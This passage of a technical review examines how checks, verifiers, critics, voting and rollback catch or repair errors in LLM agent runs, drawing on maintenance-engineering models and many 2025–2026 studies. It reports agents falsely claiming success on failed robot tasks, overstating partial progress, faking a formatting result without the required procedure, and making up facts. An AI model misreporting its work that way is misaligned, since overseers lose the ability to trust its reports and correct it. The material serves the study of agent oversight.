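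Other failures have no single flaw to measure. Rahman and colleagues found no clear first mistake in about 43% of failed runs. In 34 of their 95 runs, Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault that also contributed to the failure, although eight of these faults were in the harness. These runs are more like the Aloha aircraft, where many small cracks joined up, than like a structure with one long crack, but engineers' methods for interacting cracks are less settled than those for single cracks.

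Repeated checks of an agent may all miss the same error, as repeated inspections of an aircraft can. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents built on similar models can share weaknesses and reinforce one another's errors. Pan and colleagues' review also cites experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. Running the code or rereading the account balance is therefore likely to catch more of these missed errors than asking the same model for a second opinion.

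### A warning interval that needs no size

Maintenance engineers often have to schedule inspections for machines whose faults can't easily be measured by length. They use the P-F interval, the time from a potential failure (P), when a fault first becomes detectable, to a functional failure (F), when the machine no longer does its job. If a bearing starts to vibrate eight weeks before it seizes, its P-F interval is eight weeks, regardless of how the metal inside is deteriorating.

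The half-interval rule applies here too, according to Reliabilityweb's *RCM*. Inspecting every four weeks leaves at least four weeks to replace the bearing. Maintworld's *Maximizing the P-F Interval Through Condition-Based Maintenance* stresses that enough time must remain to plan and carry out the repair.

Agents have an advantage here because a harness can pause a run as soon as a check raises an alarm. A person can then spend an hour reading the log without using up any of the agent's remaining steps. If the agent actually stops and nothing outside the run has a deadline, the warning only has to come before the damaging step.

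But Reliabilityweb also lists conditions for using the method, and agents often don't meet them. One condition is a clear sign of potential failure. Dozens of identical waiting messages would qualify, but a false belief may produce no clear sign. Another condition is a reasonably consistent interval. In the question-answering runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, the distance from the original error to the final failure had a median of 5.5 steps, a mean of 17.9 and a maximum of 126. The median was 5 steps for made-up facts and 8.5 for misread observations, so knowing the kind of error would narrow the range only a little.

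The delay-time model, another standard maintenance method, can handle this variation. The delay time is the gap between the moment when an inspection could first find a defect and the moment when the defect causes a failure. If the delay is *h* and perfect inspections come every *T*, with their timing unrelated to the defect, the chance that one comes in time is

*h*/*T* if *h* is less than *T*, and 1 otherwise

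Averaging this over all defects gives the share that inspections can catch.

We can use the fix windows that Zhao and colleagues measured as delay times if we assume that a perfect checker could recognise each decisive error as soon as the agent made it. The window was zero steps in 39.1% of failed runs, one or two in 17.0%, three to ten in 23.7%, and more than ten in 20.2%. The table shows how many decisive errors such a checker would find before lock-in.

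| Timing of checks | Decisive errors found in time |
|---|---|
| After every step | 61% |
| After every two steps | 52–55% |
| After every five steps | 38–49% |
| After every ten steps | 29–46% |

The ranges allow for the unknown distribution of windows within each group. Even a perfect check after every step misses errors that lock in immediately, so this calculation gives a much better idea of what checking can achieve than the five-step gap between the medians.

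The model can also show the effect of blind spots shared by repeated checks. Suppose a checker runs after every step and catches 80% of errors. If each check succeeds or fails independently, the checker finds about 58% of decisive errors in time, because later checks often catch what earlier ones missed. If the checker always misses the same fifth of errors, it finds about 49% in time, because repeating the check doesn't catch any more of them.

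All these figures come from failed runs by agents from 2025. Finding an error also doesn't mean the agent will repair it. A current agent may have longer or shorter windows, so an operator would need to measure them on similar work. This takes careful labelling but doesn't require measuring an error's size.

### Fixed intervals and chosen moments

The delay-time calculation favours frequent checks because it leaves out their cost. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) includes that cost in a model where a perfect verifier checks the work every *k* steps and sends a rejected segment back to its start. If each step has an independent error rate *ε* and a check costs *c* steps, the expected cost per completed step is

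(*k* + *c*) / (*k*(1 − *ε*)ᵏ)

With a 3% error rate and a check that takes as much work as one step, checking every five steps requires the least work, equivalent to 1.40 steps per completed step. Checking after every step requires 2.06, and checking every 20 steps requires 1.93. If a check takes as much work as five steps, the best interval is about 11 steps.

In the model, the agent can always go back and redo a segment. That assumption is reasonable for code in a disposable copy but wrong for a payment or a message to a customer. An interval of five steps may therefore be the most efficient for routine work and still give an irreversible action no protection.

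Early trials also suggest that fixed intervals are a poor way to place checks. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports that a coding agent solved 76.6% of its tasks when it was checked only as it was finishing its work, which covered 4% of steps. The agent solved 75.0% when it was checked every five steps, which covered 21% of steps. The difference in success is small, but the fixed schedule needed about five times as many checks.

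*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) compared checks at fixed intervals with checks triggered by events during the run. Fixed-interval checks cost more on both benchmarks and were notably less accurate on WebArena, a test of web tasks. Runs there lasted only about ten steps, so a check every three, five or seven steps often came too early or too late.

Counting flights is a sensible way to schedule aircraft inspections because a crack grows with each flight. But the number of steps since an agent's last check is a poor guide to the danger of its next action. An agent can read files for 20 steps with little risk and then delete a database at the next step.

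Critical flaw size is therefore little help in setting an agent's alarm thresholds, but the engineers' habits are more useful. Like them, an operator can assume that a run may contain an unnoticed error, measure what the checker misses, and set stricter thresholds when the agent has more power to do damage. The thresholds have to be based on error rates, the cost of checking and the possible loss.

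*When Should Users Check?* (2025) shows how an operator could place checks to minimize total time instead of spacing them equally. Its algorithm starts at the end of a task, where the user always checks the result, and works backwards to choose the earlier checks. This total includes the time to confirm the work, find the first wrong step, correct it and redo what followed. The best place for the next check depends on the steps ahead, so the best checks in the paper's worked example are unevenly spaced, after the second, third and fifth states.

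## Trials of checking the work during a run

A well-placed check is worth having only if it improves how runs turn out. By comparing runs with and without the check, researchers can measure how many more succeed, how much extra computing the check uses, and how many runs fail because of it that would otherwise have succeeded.

### Voting on a million small steps

In the longest error-free run in these trials, a language model solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and the model had to get every one right. Even with 99.9% accuracy per move, a single attempt has essentially no chance of finishing without an error.

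The MAKER system makes a new call to the model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the position that results. MAKER throws away any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. It keeps calling the model until one answer has *k* more votes than any other, then makes that move.

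Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Each vote then moves the correct answer's lead up or down by one, and the correct answer wins with probability *p*ᵏ/(*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ). For *s* moves in a row, the chance of a perfect run is

*P* = [1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

With 99% accuracy, (1 − *p*)/*p* is 1/99. For a lead of 3, the error rate per move is about the cube of that, or 1.03 in a million. Over 1,048,575 moves, the expected number of errors is 1.08, and the chance of having none is *e*⁻¹·⁰⁸, or 34%.

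| Lead required | Chance that the wrong answer wins a move | Chance of a perfect run | Votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Essentially 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Essentially 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising the lead from 3 to 4 increases the cost by a third and nearly triples the chance of a perfect run. In general, the lead needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

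Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of 3 and the small model GPT-4.1-mini, and the full run contained no errors. The model's error rate on short replies was around one in a thousand, lower than in the example. At exactly that rate, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of success with a lead of 3.

Small subtasks keep the voting affordable. If each call had to produce many moves, two calls would seldom agree on all of them, so MAKER would need far more calls to reach a decision. With 99% accuracy on each move and a fixed voting lead, assigning 100 moves to each call would multiply the expected cost by 2.7, and assigning 1,000 would multiply it by about 23,000.

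The formula also assumes that votes are independent. In a trial, the model attempted each of 10,000 positions twice and got none wrong both times. But a few moves in the full run were unusually hard for the model, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Throwing away suspicious replies barely changed the average error rate and helped mainly by reducing the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

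Voting fails on steps the model usually gets wrong, and extra votes make the result worse. If the model answers a step correctly only 40% of the time, requiring a lead of 3 votes gives the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of 4 gives it 16%.

The Towers of Hanoi is a favourable case for this method. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. A short description of the disks contains everything the next call needs. Each move has one correct answer, which lets MAKER compare votes by exact matching. Because the researchers knew all the answers, they could also measure the model's accuracy in advance.

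An agent repairing software has to work out the steps itself, and two good repairs may share no lines of code. Many failed runs also start from a bad plan, and voting on how to carry out that plan would not fix it. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where the agents also vote on how to divide up the problem, but multiplication too has exact answers.

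### Looking at the environment again

When a step has no known answer to compare against, a checker can inspect what the agent changed. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divided the work among three roles. A manager chooses the next subtask and writes down what would count as finishing it. An executor does the subtask with a fresh context. An auditor then inspects the files, programs or screen but may not change them. The manager marks the subtask as done only if the auditor found evidence that it was.

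In one test, the agent had to apply heading styles to a document. Working alone, it made the headings look right without following the required procedure, and it scored zero. With the harness, the auditor read the document's underlying code to confirm the style of all 15 headings, and the run scored 0.89 out of 1.

The table shows results for the same model, Qwen 3.7-Plus, with and without the harness.

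| Benchmark | Success without | Success with | Tokens used, compared with baseline | Auditor's share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench (desktop and command-line work) | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times | 19% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (long office tasks) | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times (output only) | 25% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 69.7% | 77.2% | 0.76 times | 38% |

These gains are large, but they don't all come from auditing. The harness also breaks up the task, clears the context between subtasks and keeps a list of the remaining work. Ma and colleagues didn't test a version without the auditor. On OSWorld, the agent in the harness could use the command line, while the baseline could only click and type.

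The harness's effect on token use depended on the model as well as the task. On 17 WeaveBench games, it roughly tripled Qwen's token use but cut Claude Opus 4.7's by a third. Ma and colleagues suggest that a stronger model needs fewer rounds of correction.

With the harness, successes on Terminal-Bench fell from 11 of 12 runs to 9 in mathematics and from 19 of 24 to 16 in data science, though they rose from 16 of 27 to 24 in system administration. These numbers are small, but a plausible reason for the losses is that the manager can misunderstand what a task requires. The auditor can then find good evidence that the agent met the manager's requirements, even though the work is wrong.

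Checking the real state of the environment can also correct an agent's report of its own work. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) tested cases where an agent had finished only some parts of a job and overstated its progress. Checks raised the share of correct final reports by 52 percentage points, but this estimate comes from only 27 pairs of runs and has a confidence interval of 26 to 78 points. A GPT model in the study gained nothing from the checks because it already reported its results cautiously.

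### Verifiers that interrupt

In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), an agent submits claims to a second agent, the verifier, as it works. The verifier checks them in the background and sends back a counterexample if it finds one. On one problem from FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics, the agent first reached the same wrong answer with and without the verifier. When the verifier was running, it refuted that answer, and the agent then found the right one.

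Across three benchmarks, 30 tasks succeeded only with the verifier and 9 only without it. Some of these differences must come from random variation between runs, but chance alone would very rarely produce a split this uneven.

More checking doesn't always help. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, a coding agent proposes several actions at a step, and a verifier picks one. Using this method with three proposals at every step solved 76.2% of tasks at 2.16 times the cost of the agent alone. Checking only near the end, as described earlier, solved 76.6%. When the researchers told the agent about the verifier and asked for varied proposals, the success rate fell to 70.2%, apparently because the agent changed how it moved from exploring the code to fixing it.

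Other verifiers block an action before it takes effect. Althoubi argues that some false alarms are acceptable here, because an agent can recover more easily from a wrongly blocked command than from one that silently damages a file. Some of these checks never raise a false alarm, such as the check that a command's program is installed. False alarms come from checks that compare the command with an incomplete reference.

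Counting refusals can make a verifier look better than it is. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) describes a set-up that lets an action through after repeated refusals. If the verifier stops three unsafe proposals and lets the fourth through, it has stopped three of four, or 75%, but the unsafe action still happens. The study's verifiers intercepted many bad actions, but few runs finished their tasks safely.

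### The same intervention can rescue or disrupt

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that a good detector can make an agent worse. The researchers trained a small model, the critic, to predict from a partial run whether an agent would fail. On tasks it had not seen, the critic scored 0.94 at telling failures from successes, where guessing would score 0.5. When it predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or added a warning.

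The table shows the effect of undoing the last action. HotPotQA is a set of questions that require facts from several documents, and ALFWorld is the household game.

| Agent | HotPotQA without critic | HotPotQA with critic | ALFWorld without critic | ALFWorld with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 16.1% | 16.6% |

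The intervention cost MiniMax 26 percentage points on HotPotQA but did no harm on ALFWorld, where there were few successes to spoil. If *f* is the agent's usual failure rate, *r* the share of failures that the intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successes that it disrupts, then

change in success rate = *fr* − (1 − *f*)*d*

The intervention helps only if the agent's failure rate, *f*, is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*), where *r* is the share of failures it rescues and *d* is the share of successes it disrupts. In a trial of 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen failed 89% of the time, and the intervention rescued about 12% of failures and disrupted about 56% of successes. With these rates, the expected gain is 4.5 percentage points, close to the 4.7 that Vasudev and colleagues measured. For an agent that failed only 40% of the time, the same rescue and disruption rates would cause a loss of 29 points.

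On HotPotQA, nearly all the harm came from interventions at the first or second step, in runs where the agent would otherwise have succeeded at once. After losing a correct answer, an agent often switched to an unnecessary search, which led to more interventions. Qwen solved 57% of tasks without interventions and 49% when they came at random but as often as the critic's. Better timing recovered some of that loss, with Qwen solving 51% with the critic and 53% when the harness could intervene only after step five.

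Vasudev and colleagues compared runs with and without intervention and estimated that even a critic with perfect foresight would have raised success on HotPotQA by only 4 to 8 points. Perfect selection between two finished attempts, the kind of choice Scout makes, would have raised it by 7 to 11 points.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, measured rescue and disruption more directly. They ran Qwen3-14B on ALFWorld and, a quarter of the way through, showed it the observation from two actions earlier in place of the current one. They then split the run into two copies with the same history. In one, the harness made the agent look around again, which they call a refresh. The other continued without a refresh.

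On 106 tasks, an immediate refresh after an outdated observation rescued 17 runs and disrupted 10. When the observation was correct, a refresh rescued 2 runs and disrupted 6. The average effect of a refresh therefore depends on how often the agent's information is wrong.

Xiao and colleagues used such pairs to train a program that decides whether to refresh. It estimates the chance that an observation was wrong, and the chance of success with and without a refresh. They tested it on 75 new tasks, running each once with correct observations and three times with different faults. The success rate rose from 70.3% to 73.3%. The program rescued 11 runs and disrupted 2, and it never intervened when the observation was correct.

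That result is good evidence for choosing when to intervene, but weaker evidence for this method of choosing. A simpler program that looked only for suspicious observations gained 1.7 points, and the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. Three-quarters of the test runs also had a planted fault. Most of the gain came from runs with observations that were two actions out of date, where success rose by 9.3 points. If only 5% of runs had that fault and the rest had none, the overall gain would be about half a point.

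These trials used fairly small or older models, so agents on newer models may cope better with interruptions. The kind of message could matter too. The verifier that rescued 30 tasks and lost 9 sent counterexamples, which give an agent much more information than a warning that it will probably fail.

### Asking the same model again

An agent's own model can review its work without new tools or information. MAKER shows that repeated answers from one model remove slips that vary from one attempt to the next. But if a page is misleading and the model misreads it nine times out of ten, a second reading will usually repeat the mistake.

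Tests of self-correction mostly fit this explanation. Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning without outside evidence. In the 2025 running-sum experiment, asking models to check their own answers only partly reduced the damage from earlier errors.

Vasudev and colleagues tried replacing the critic's standard warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model, which had read the task and the run so far. On HotPotQA, Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it achieved with no intervention. MiniMax's success rate fell from 36.7% to 24.7%, compared with 64.0% with no intervention.

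Xiao and colleagues also compared a refresh with asking the agent to reconsider its plan without looking again. A refresh four actions after an outdated observation raised success by 13.4 points, while reconsidering at the same point raised it by 1.5. When nothing was wrong, an immediate request to reconsider lowered success by 14.9 points.

New information can't fully explain that difference, however. In a third version, the harness looked around but hid the result from the agent, and success still rose by 10.5 points. This version also rescued eight of the ten runs that a full refresh had rescued. The extra action may have interrupted an unproductive pattern, but the experiment doesn't show why reconsidering the plan failed to do the same.

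A model can do fairly well at the narrower task of checking whether an action did what was expected. In *As Expected?* (2026), the agent states what it expects an action to do, and the same model then compares this with what happened and interrupts the run if they don't match. It skips the check for actions that only gather information. The model judged 87% of easy cases correctly but only 65% of hard ones, so it was less reliable where the agent was likely to need help.

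*RUIBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, offers the best evidence on the other side. Claude Code wrongly claimed success in 82% of its failed runs and Codex in 71%. A fresh judge that saw only the final camera images, which the agents had already received, recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. Removing the agent's history and asking one direct question can evidently reveal a failure that the agent missed. These figures cover only false claims, so they don't show how often the judge would reject a true one. The judge also assessed the claims after the runs had ended, not during them. In a separate trial, automatically retrying failed actions reduced the share of failed runs that ended in a claim of success, but didn't increase the number of tasks completed.

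### How many failures a judge might have reached

Checking looks more effective in retrospective estimates than in these trials. For each of their 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues had a language model decide which controls could have detected the error and acted on it. A run could count towards several controls.

| Control | Runs it might have reached | Runs where it was the most direct control |
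|---|---|---|
| An independent judge reading the unused evidence | 74% | 11 |
| A fixed statement of the task and its limits | 67% | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 43% | 17 |
| A rule for stopping stalled runs | 40% | 14 |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% | 20 |
| Human review | 33% | 0 |
| Tests | 21% | 8 |

A judge can be used in the most runs because it can check almost anything, but other controls were often more direct. For example, many runs went wrong when an agent made up a fact, and a rule against storing facts without a source would have kept that fact out of the record.

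The 74% is only an estimate of reach, since nobody has rerun the tasks with a judge. The agents would also have had to act on the judge's findings, and no response to a problem in these runs completely removed the wrong state.

Because every run in the sample had failed, the estimate also leaves out disruption, in which a judge's intervention causes a run to fail that would have succeeded. Suppose an agent fails 30% of its tasks, a judge reaches 74% of those failures, and the agent repairs half of the failures the judge reaches. Without disruption, the success rate would rise by 11 percentage points. If the judge disrupted 16% of the runs that would have succeeded, that gain would disappear.

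## Trials of checkpoints and rollback

A check can reveal an error without removing it. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents often changed their next action but kept the false belief behind the error. Rollback removes the wrong state by returning the run to a checkpoint, a copy of the run's state that the harness saved before the error.

### What a checkpoint holds

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems that save and restore agents in *Safe to Resume?* and sorted them by what each system restores. The table shows the five they describe in detail.

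| System | What it can restore | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, CrewAI | Messages, progress and intermediate results | Files, running programs, outside services |
| Hermes, Cline | Project files and some or all of the conversation | Running programs, files elsewhere, outside services |
| E2B | All files, memory and running programs in a sandbox | Outside services |

None of these checkpoint tools can take back an email or a payment. The restored parts also have to match. Cline lets a user restore the files, the task history or both. Restoring only the files leaves a history that refers to code that no longer exists, while restoring only the history leaves files that it doesn't mention. Such mismatches can also create security weaknesses, because an earlier approval or passed check may no longer apply to the state from which the agent resumes.

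Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system that saves the agent's context and its working directory together at every model call. In one of their tasks, GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library for reading astronomical images and then catalogue a set of image files. Six of the files were deliberately broken, and the agent had to leave them unchanged. It ran the catalogue program in the wrong mode, which overwrote the broken files with valid ones. The rollback had five steps:

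1. The agent noticed that it was stuck after an automatic checker had rejected its work.
2. It chose a restore point just before the catalogue run, so that it would keep its finished repairs to the library.
3. The harness restored the files and the context to that point. This brought back the broken files and removed the abandoned steps from the agent's history.
4. The harness added a note that the agent had written before going back, which warned that the wrong mode destroyed files.
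5. The agent ran the catalogue program in the right mode and met all ten requirements.

Without rollback, the same model tried to recreate the broken files, but its versions differed from the originals and it met only nine of the ten requirements. When it had to start from scratch after each failure, each restart restored the broken files but also erased its repairs to the library. It restarted 26 times and never met all ten requirements.

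### Going back or carrying on

Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After each submission, the checker showed the agent the first requirement it had failed. A run ended when the agent met every requirement or failed the same one five times in a row.

| What the agent did after a failure | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Carried on from where it was | 62.2% | 33.7% |
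| Carried on, while a small model blocked actions it judged unsafe | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Started again with notes on earlier attempts | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Could roll back with AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

For GPT-5.4, starting again with notes accounted for about 16 of the 26 points gained, and being able to keep the good part of a run added the other ten. For GPT-5.4 mini, rollback beat starting again by eight points, a difference that could be due to chance.

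These tasks suit rollback unusually well because many involve operations that ordinary tools can't reverse, such as dropping a database column or overwriting a source file. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers built for general command-line work, AgentRewind raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 78.7% to 83.1%, a gain of four tasks out of 89. Starting again lowered the rate from 78.7% to 70.8%.

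The checker also detected many of the errors. Outside a benchmark, an agent seldom has a program that checks every requirement and rejects unfinished work, and error detection is poor without one. Zhuang and colleagues set no limit on steps or tokens and did not report how many the extra attempts used, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain under a fixed limit.

In a further test, they took 50 runs that had ended in repeated failure and continued each twice from the same state. Agents that could only carry on recovered 8% of the runs, while agents that could roll back recovered 30%.

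Zhao and colleagues measured lock-in points in agents that had no rollback, so agents with rollback may be able to recover later than those points suggest. In the website run, GPT-5 saw the first sign of trouble long after lock-in. With a checkpoint from before its error, it could still have gone back and lost about 20 steps of work instead of the whole task. Rollback can therefore make a late alarm useful if the checkpoint covers everything the error changed. Even with rollback, though, 70% of the 50 stuck runs failed.

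### Keeping a note of the failed attempt

An agent that rolls back without a note on what went wrong won't remember its mistake and may repeat it. Zhuang and colleagues tested this by removing one part of AgentRewind at a time.

| Version | GPT-5.4's success |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Restores the files but not the context | 65.9% |
| Restores both, but keeps no note | 51.2% |
| Restores the context but not the files | 43.9% |
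| No rollback at all | 62.2% |

Rollback without a note did worse than no rollback, because it removes the failed attempts from the agent's context and the agent can then repeat them until it has failed five times. Restoring the context but not the files did even worse, probably because the files still contained changes that the agent's context no longer showed.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces rollback-induced reflection (RIR) and reports a smaller effect. The paper tests RIR with DeepSeek-V3 on ScienceWorld, a text game in which agents carry out school science experiments. The table counts both the agent's steps and the extra model calls used to review the run, choose a restore point and write the note.

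| Version | Success | Steps per task | Extra model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note only, no rollback | 70.5% | 36.5 | 8.1 |
| Rollback only, no note | 69.4% | 46.7 | 11.8 |
| Both | 76.8% | 42.4 | 9.9 |

An agent with neither rollback nor the note solved 67.9%, so each added little alone, but together they added nine points. The agent with both also took fewer steps than the one with rollback alone, presumably because it repeated fewer mistakes. Leaving out the note had a much larger effect in AgentRewind's tests, but those tests ended a run after five identical failures, which penalises repetition heavily.

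A note can also mislead the agent after a rollback. Suppose an agent in the game picks up a thermometer, fails, and returns to a point before it found it. The note "I have the thermometer" is now false, but "the thermometer was in the kitchen" is still useful. RIR therefore keeps the goal, facts about the environment, milestones from earlier attempts and the reason for the last failure, but not the agent's current position or possessions. It treats any observation that depended on an undone action as needing to be checked again.

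### When to go back and how far

In AgentRewind, the agent decides when to roll back. In RIR, a reviewer that runs on the same language model as the agent decides whether to continue or go back. Reviews take place on a schedule, and the agent can also ask for one. If the run continues, the reviewer rates the urgency of the next review from 0 to 1. With the default settings, that review comes after 4 steps at the highest urgency and after 8 at the lowest.

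On ScienceWorld, the agent solved 76.8% of tasks with this combination, 74.5% with reviews only at fixed intervals, and 73.4% with reviews only at its own request. Combining requests with a fixed schedule led to more reviews and rollbacks, but the agent solved 69.0% of tasks. Intervening more often didn't improve results, as was also the case with the critics that interrupt agents.

Choosing a restore point involves a similar trade-off, because going back too far discards good work and not going back far enough leaves the cause of the problem in place. RIR narrows the run to a stretch that probably contains the cause, then picks the latest checkpoint in that stretch where the obstacle is absent. Each rollback needs about three extra model calls, two to choose the restore point and one to write the note.

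Yu and colleagues compared RIR with five other methods on ScienceWorld, the household game ALFWorld and GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools. With three models, RIR's average success rate was 3.0 to 6.6 points higher than that of the best other method. GA-Rollback, an earlier rollback method, rolled back about three times per task on ScienceWorld, and RIR about once. With DeepSeek-V3, GA-Rollback averaged 47.7% across the three benchmarks, compared with 62.9% for an agent with no recovery method. Rollback, like a verifier, can evidently disrupt a run that was going well.

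### Repairing an error without going back

Many agents have no checkpoint to return to and have to repair their errors with further actions. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) measured how well agents do this. They collected 129 errors, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line, that agents had made on their own in customer service, tool use and everyday phone apps. They then restored the situation just after each error and let 12 models take over, with four levels of help.

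A complete recovery meant fixing the error, leaving everything else intact and finishing the task. In customer service, the agent also had to follow company policy and tell the customer about the error.

| Help given | GPT-6.1-sol fixed the error | GPT-6.1-sol recovered completely | All models fixed the error | All models recovered completely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
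| A notice that an earlier action was wrong | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Which action was wrong | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| What it changed and how to repair it | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

GPT-6.1-sol performed best, though it didn't attempt the phone app tasks. Telling a model exactly which action was wrong barely helped, so even a perfect detector of first mistakes might rescue few runs by itself. Most models also needed a way to undo the damage. Restoring a checkpoint can do this for the state it covers, but Dokme and colleagues did not test rollback.

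The low rates partly reflect the choice of errors. Dokme and colleagues proved that 15 of the errors were impossible to fix and found no fix for another 57. On the customer service and tool-use errors with a known fix, GPT-6.1-sol with a repair plan recovered completely in 54% of cases. Most of the 12 models were also fairly small, and they usually had to continue a run that another model had started.

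Failed attempts raised the number of model calls needed for repair. On the same fixable errors, GPT-6.1-sol used 21 model calls per complete recovery, counting its failed attempts, while Llama-3.3-70B used 415. In 13 of the 84 tool-use runs in which a model with a repair plan fixed the error, the model later undid the fix.

A run could also complete its task without repairing the error. In the phone app tests, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own tests still contained the original error, and some of them still had a duplicate payment.

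Dokme and colleagues followed 30 of the original tool-use runs step by step to see when repair became impossible. They could identify the exact moment in nine runs, and each time it was when the agent took the wrong action. In 14 others, the error was still fixable at the end of the run. Avoiding the nine losses would have required a check before the action or a checkpoint that covered the state the action changed.

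### How often to save

Since the 1970s, supercomputer operators have had to decide how often to save a calculation's progress, because a hardware fault will probably interrupt a calculation that runs for days. Each save takes time, but saving more often leaves less work to repeat after a fault.

Suppose that a save costs *C* steps of work, faults occur at a rate of *λ* per step, and *W* is the number of steps between saves. Saving then costs *C*/*W* per step. If the program crashes and everyone notices at once, the crash comes on average halfway between two saves and wastes *W*/2 steps, so repeated work costs *λW*/2 per step. The total is smallest at

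*W* = √(2*C*/*λ*)

This is the Young-Daly interval, named after John Young, who published it in 1974, and John Daly, who refined it in 2006.

A silent error doesn't stop the program, so the next save may copy the error along with everything else. Researchers in high-performance computing, including Anne Benoit and Yves Robert, therefore added a verification before each save, at a cost of *V*. Because the error comes to light only at that verification, the whole segment is wasted instead of half of it. Repeated work now costs *λW* per step and saving costs (*V* + *C*)/*W*, which gives

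*W* = √((*V* + *C*)/*λ*)

Most agent errors are silent in this sense. If verifying and saving each take as much work as one step, *V* + *C* = 2. With a 3% error rate per step, the interval is √(2/0.03), or about 8 steps. An exact calculation gives 1.56 steps of work for each useful step when saving every 8 steps, compared with 1.66 when saving every 4 and 1.79 when saving every 16. A moderately wrong interval therefore adds little work.

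With these numbers, the formula for crashes also gives about 8 steps, but only because *V* and *C* are equal. Silent errors add about twice as much overhead as crashes.

For agents, saving usually takes much less work than verifying. AgentRewind records only the changes to files, so it can save after every model call and tool call. If saving takes almost no work, the best interval shrinks to five or six steps, the same as for checks alone. The harness can still save at every step to give the agent more restore points. RIR's default is similar, at 4 to 8 steps between reviews. In Yu and colleagues' test on ScienceWorld, a range of 2 to 8 steps did slightly better, solving 77.5% of tasks compared with 76.8% for the default.

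The formula assumes a perfect verifier. If a verifier misses 20% of bad segments, about 5% of the 8-step segments it approves contain an error. After ten approved saves, there is a 42% chance that the saved state contains at least one error. A harness that keeps only the latest copy could not then remove the error. Keeping older copies solves this but means repeating more work. AgentRewind offers the agent up to 80 restore points.

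Hermes saves a copy just before the agent writes a file or runs a command that Hermes recognises as destructive, rather than at fixed intervals. These are the points the agent is most likely to need to return to. But Hermes leaves out files larger than 10 MB, so a sizeable database would probably be missing from the copy.

### Faults that return after a restore

Wang and colleagues estimated that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough to recover in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In another 56, the plan, task description or stopping rule was faulty, and the agent would have repeated the fault because a restored agent has the same plan and instructions as before. In the remaining four, the fault had spread to state that other agents shared.

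Like the estimates for other controls, this one rests on a language model's judgment rather than on reruns. It also assumes a plain restore, with no note to the agent about what went wrong. If the plan said to search the wrong website, such a note could lead the agent to a different plan, so rollback with a note might rescue more than 35 runs. It might also rescue fewer, because a saved copy can't detect an error, so something else has to detect it first. For only one run, the model counted checkpointing among the controls that would have both detected and reached the error.

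In 92 of these 95 runs, there was also no action that changed a system other people used. Rollback would look worse on work that involves payments, messages and customer records.

### Payments made twice

If an agent pays a bill and is then restored to a checkpoint from before the payment, the money is still gone, but the agent has no record of paying. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ACRFence* with a simulated bank and Claude Code running on the model Qwen3-32B. A user asks the agent to send $500. The transfer succeeds, but a malformed reply from another service crashes the agent, and the harness restores it to a point before the transfer. The agent then sends another $500.

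Banks and payment companies normally prevent duplicate payments by attaching a unique key to each request and ignoring a second request with the same key. An ordinary program can retry with exactly the same request, but a restored language model writes the request again. In all ten trials with a restore, the model made up a new key and the bank treated the request as a new transfer. This happened in none of the ten trials without a restore. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guaranteed each outside action would happen only once.

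An agent can lose track of what it has done even without a rollback. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) let a server carry out a request and then dropped its reply, so the agent saw only an error. Two small Llama models with a rule to retry after any error duplicated the request's effect in 53% of 960 trials. Attaching keys that identify repeated requests reduced this only to 45%, because just three of the 12 services supported them, though those three had no duplicates.

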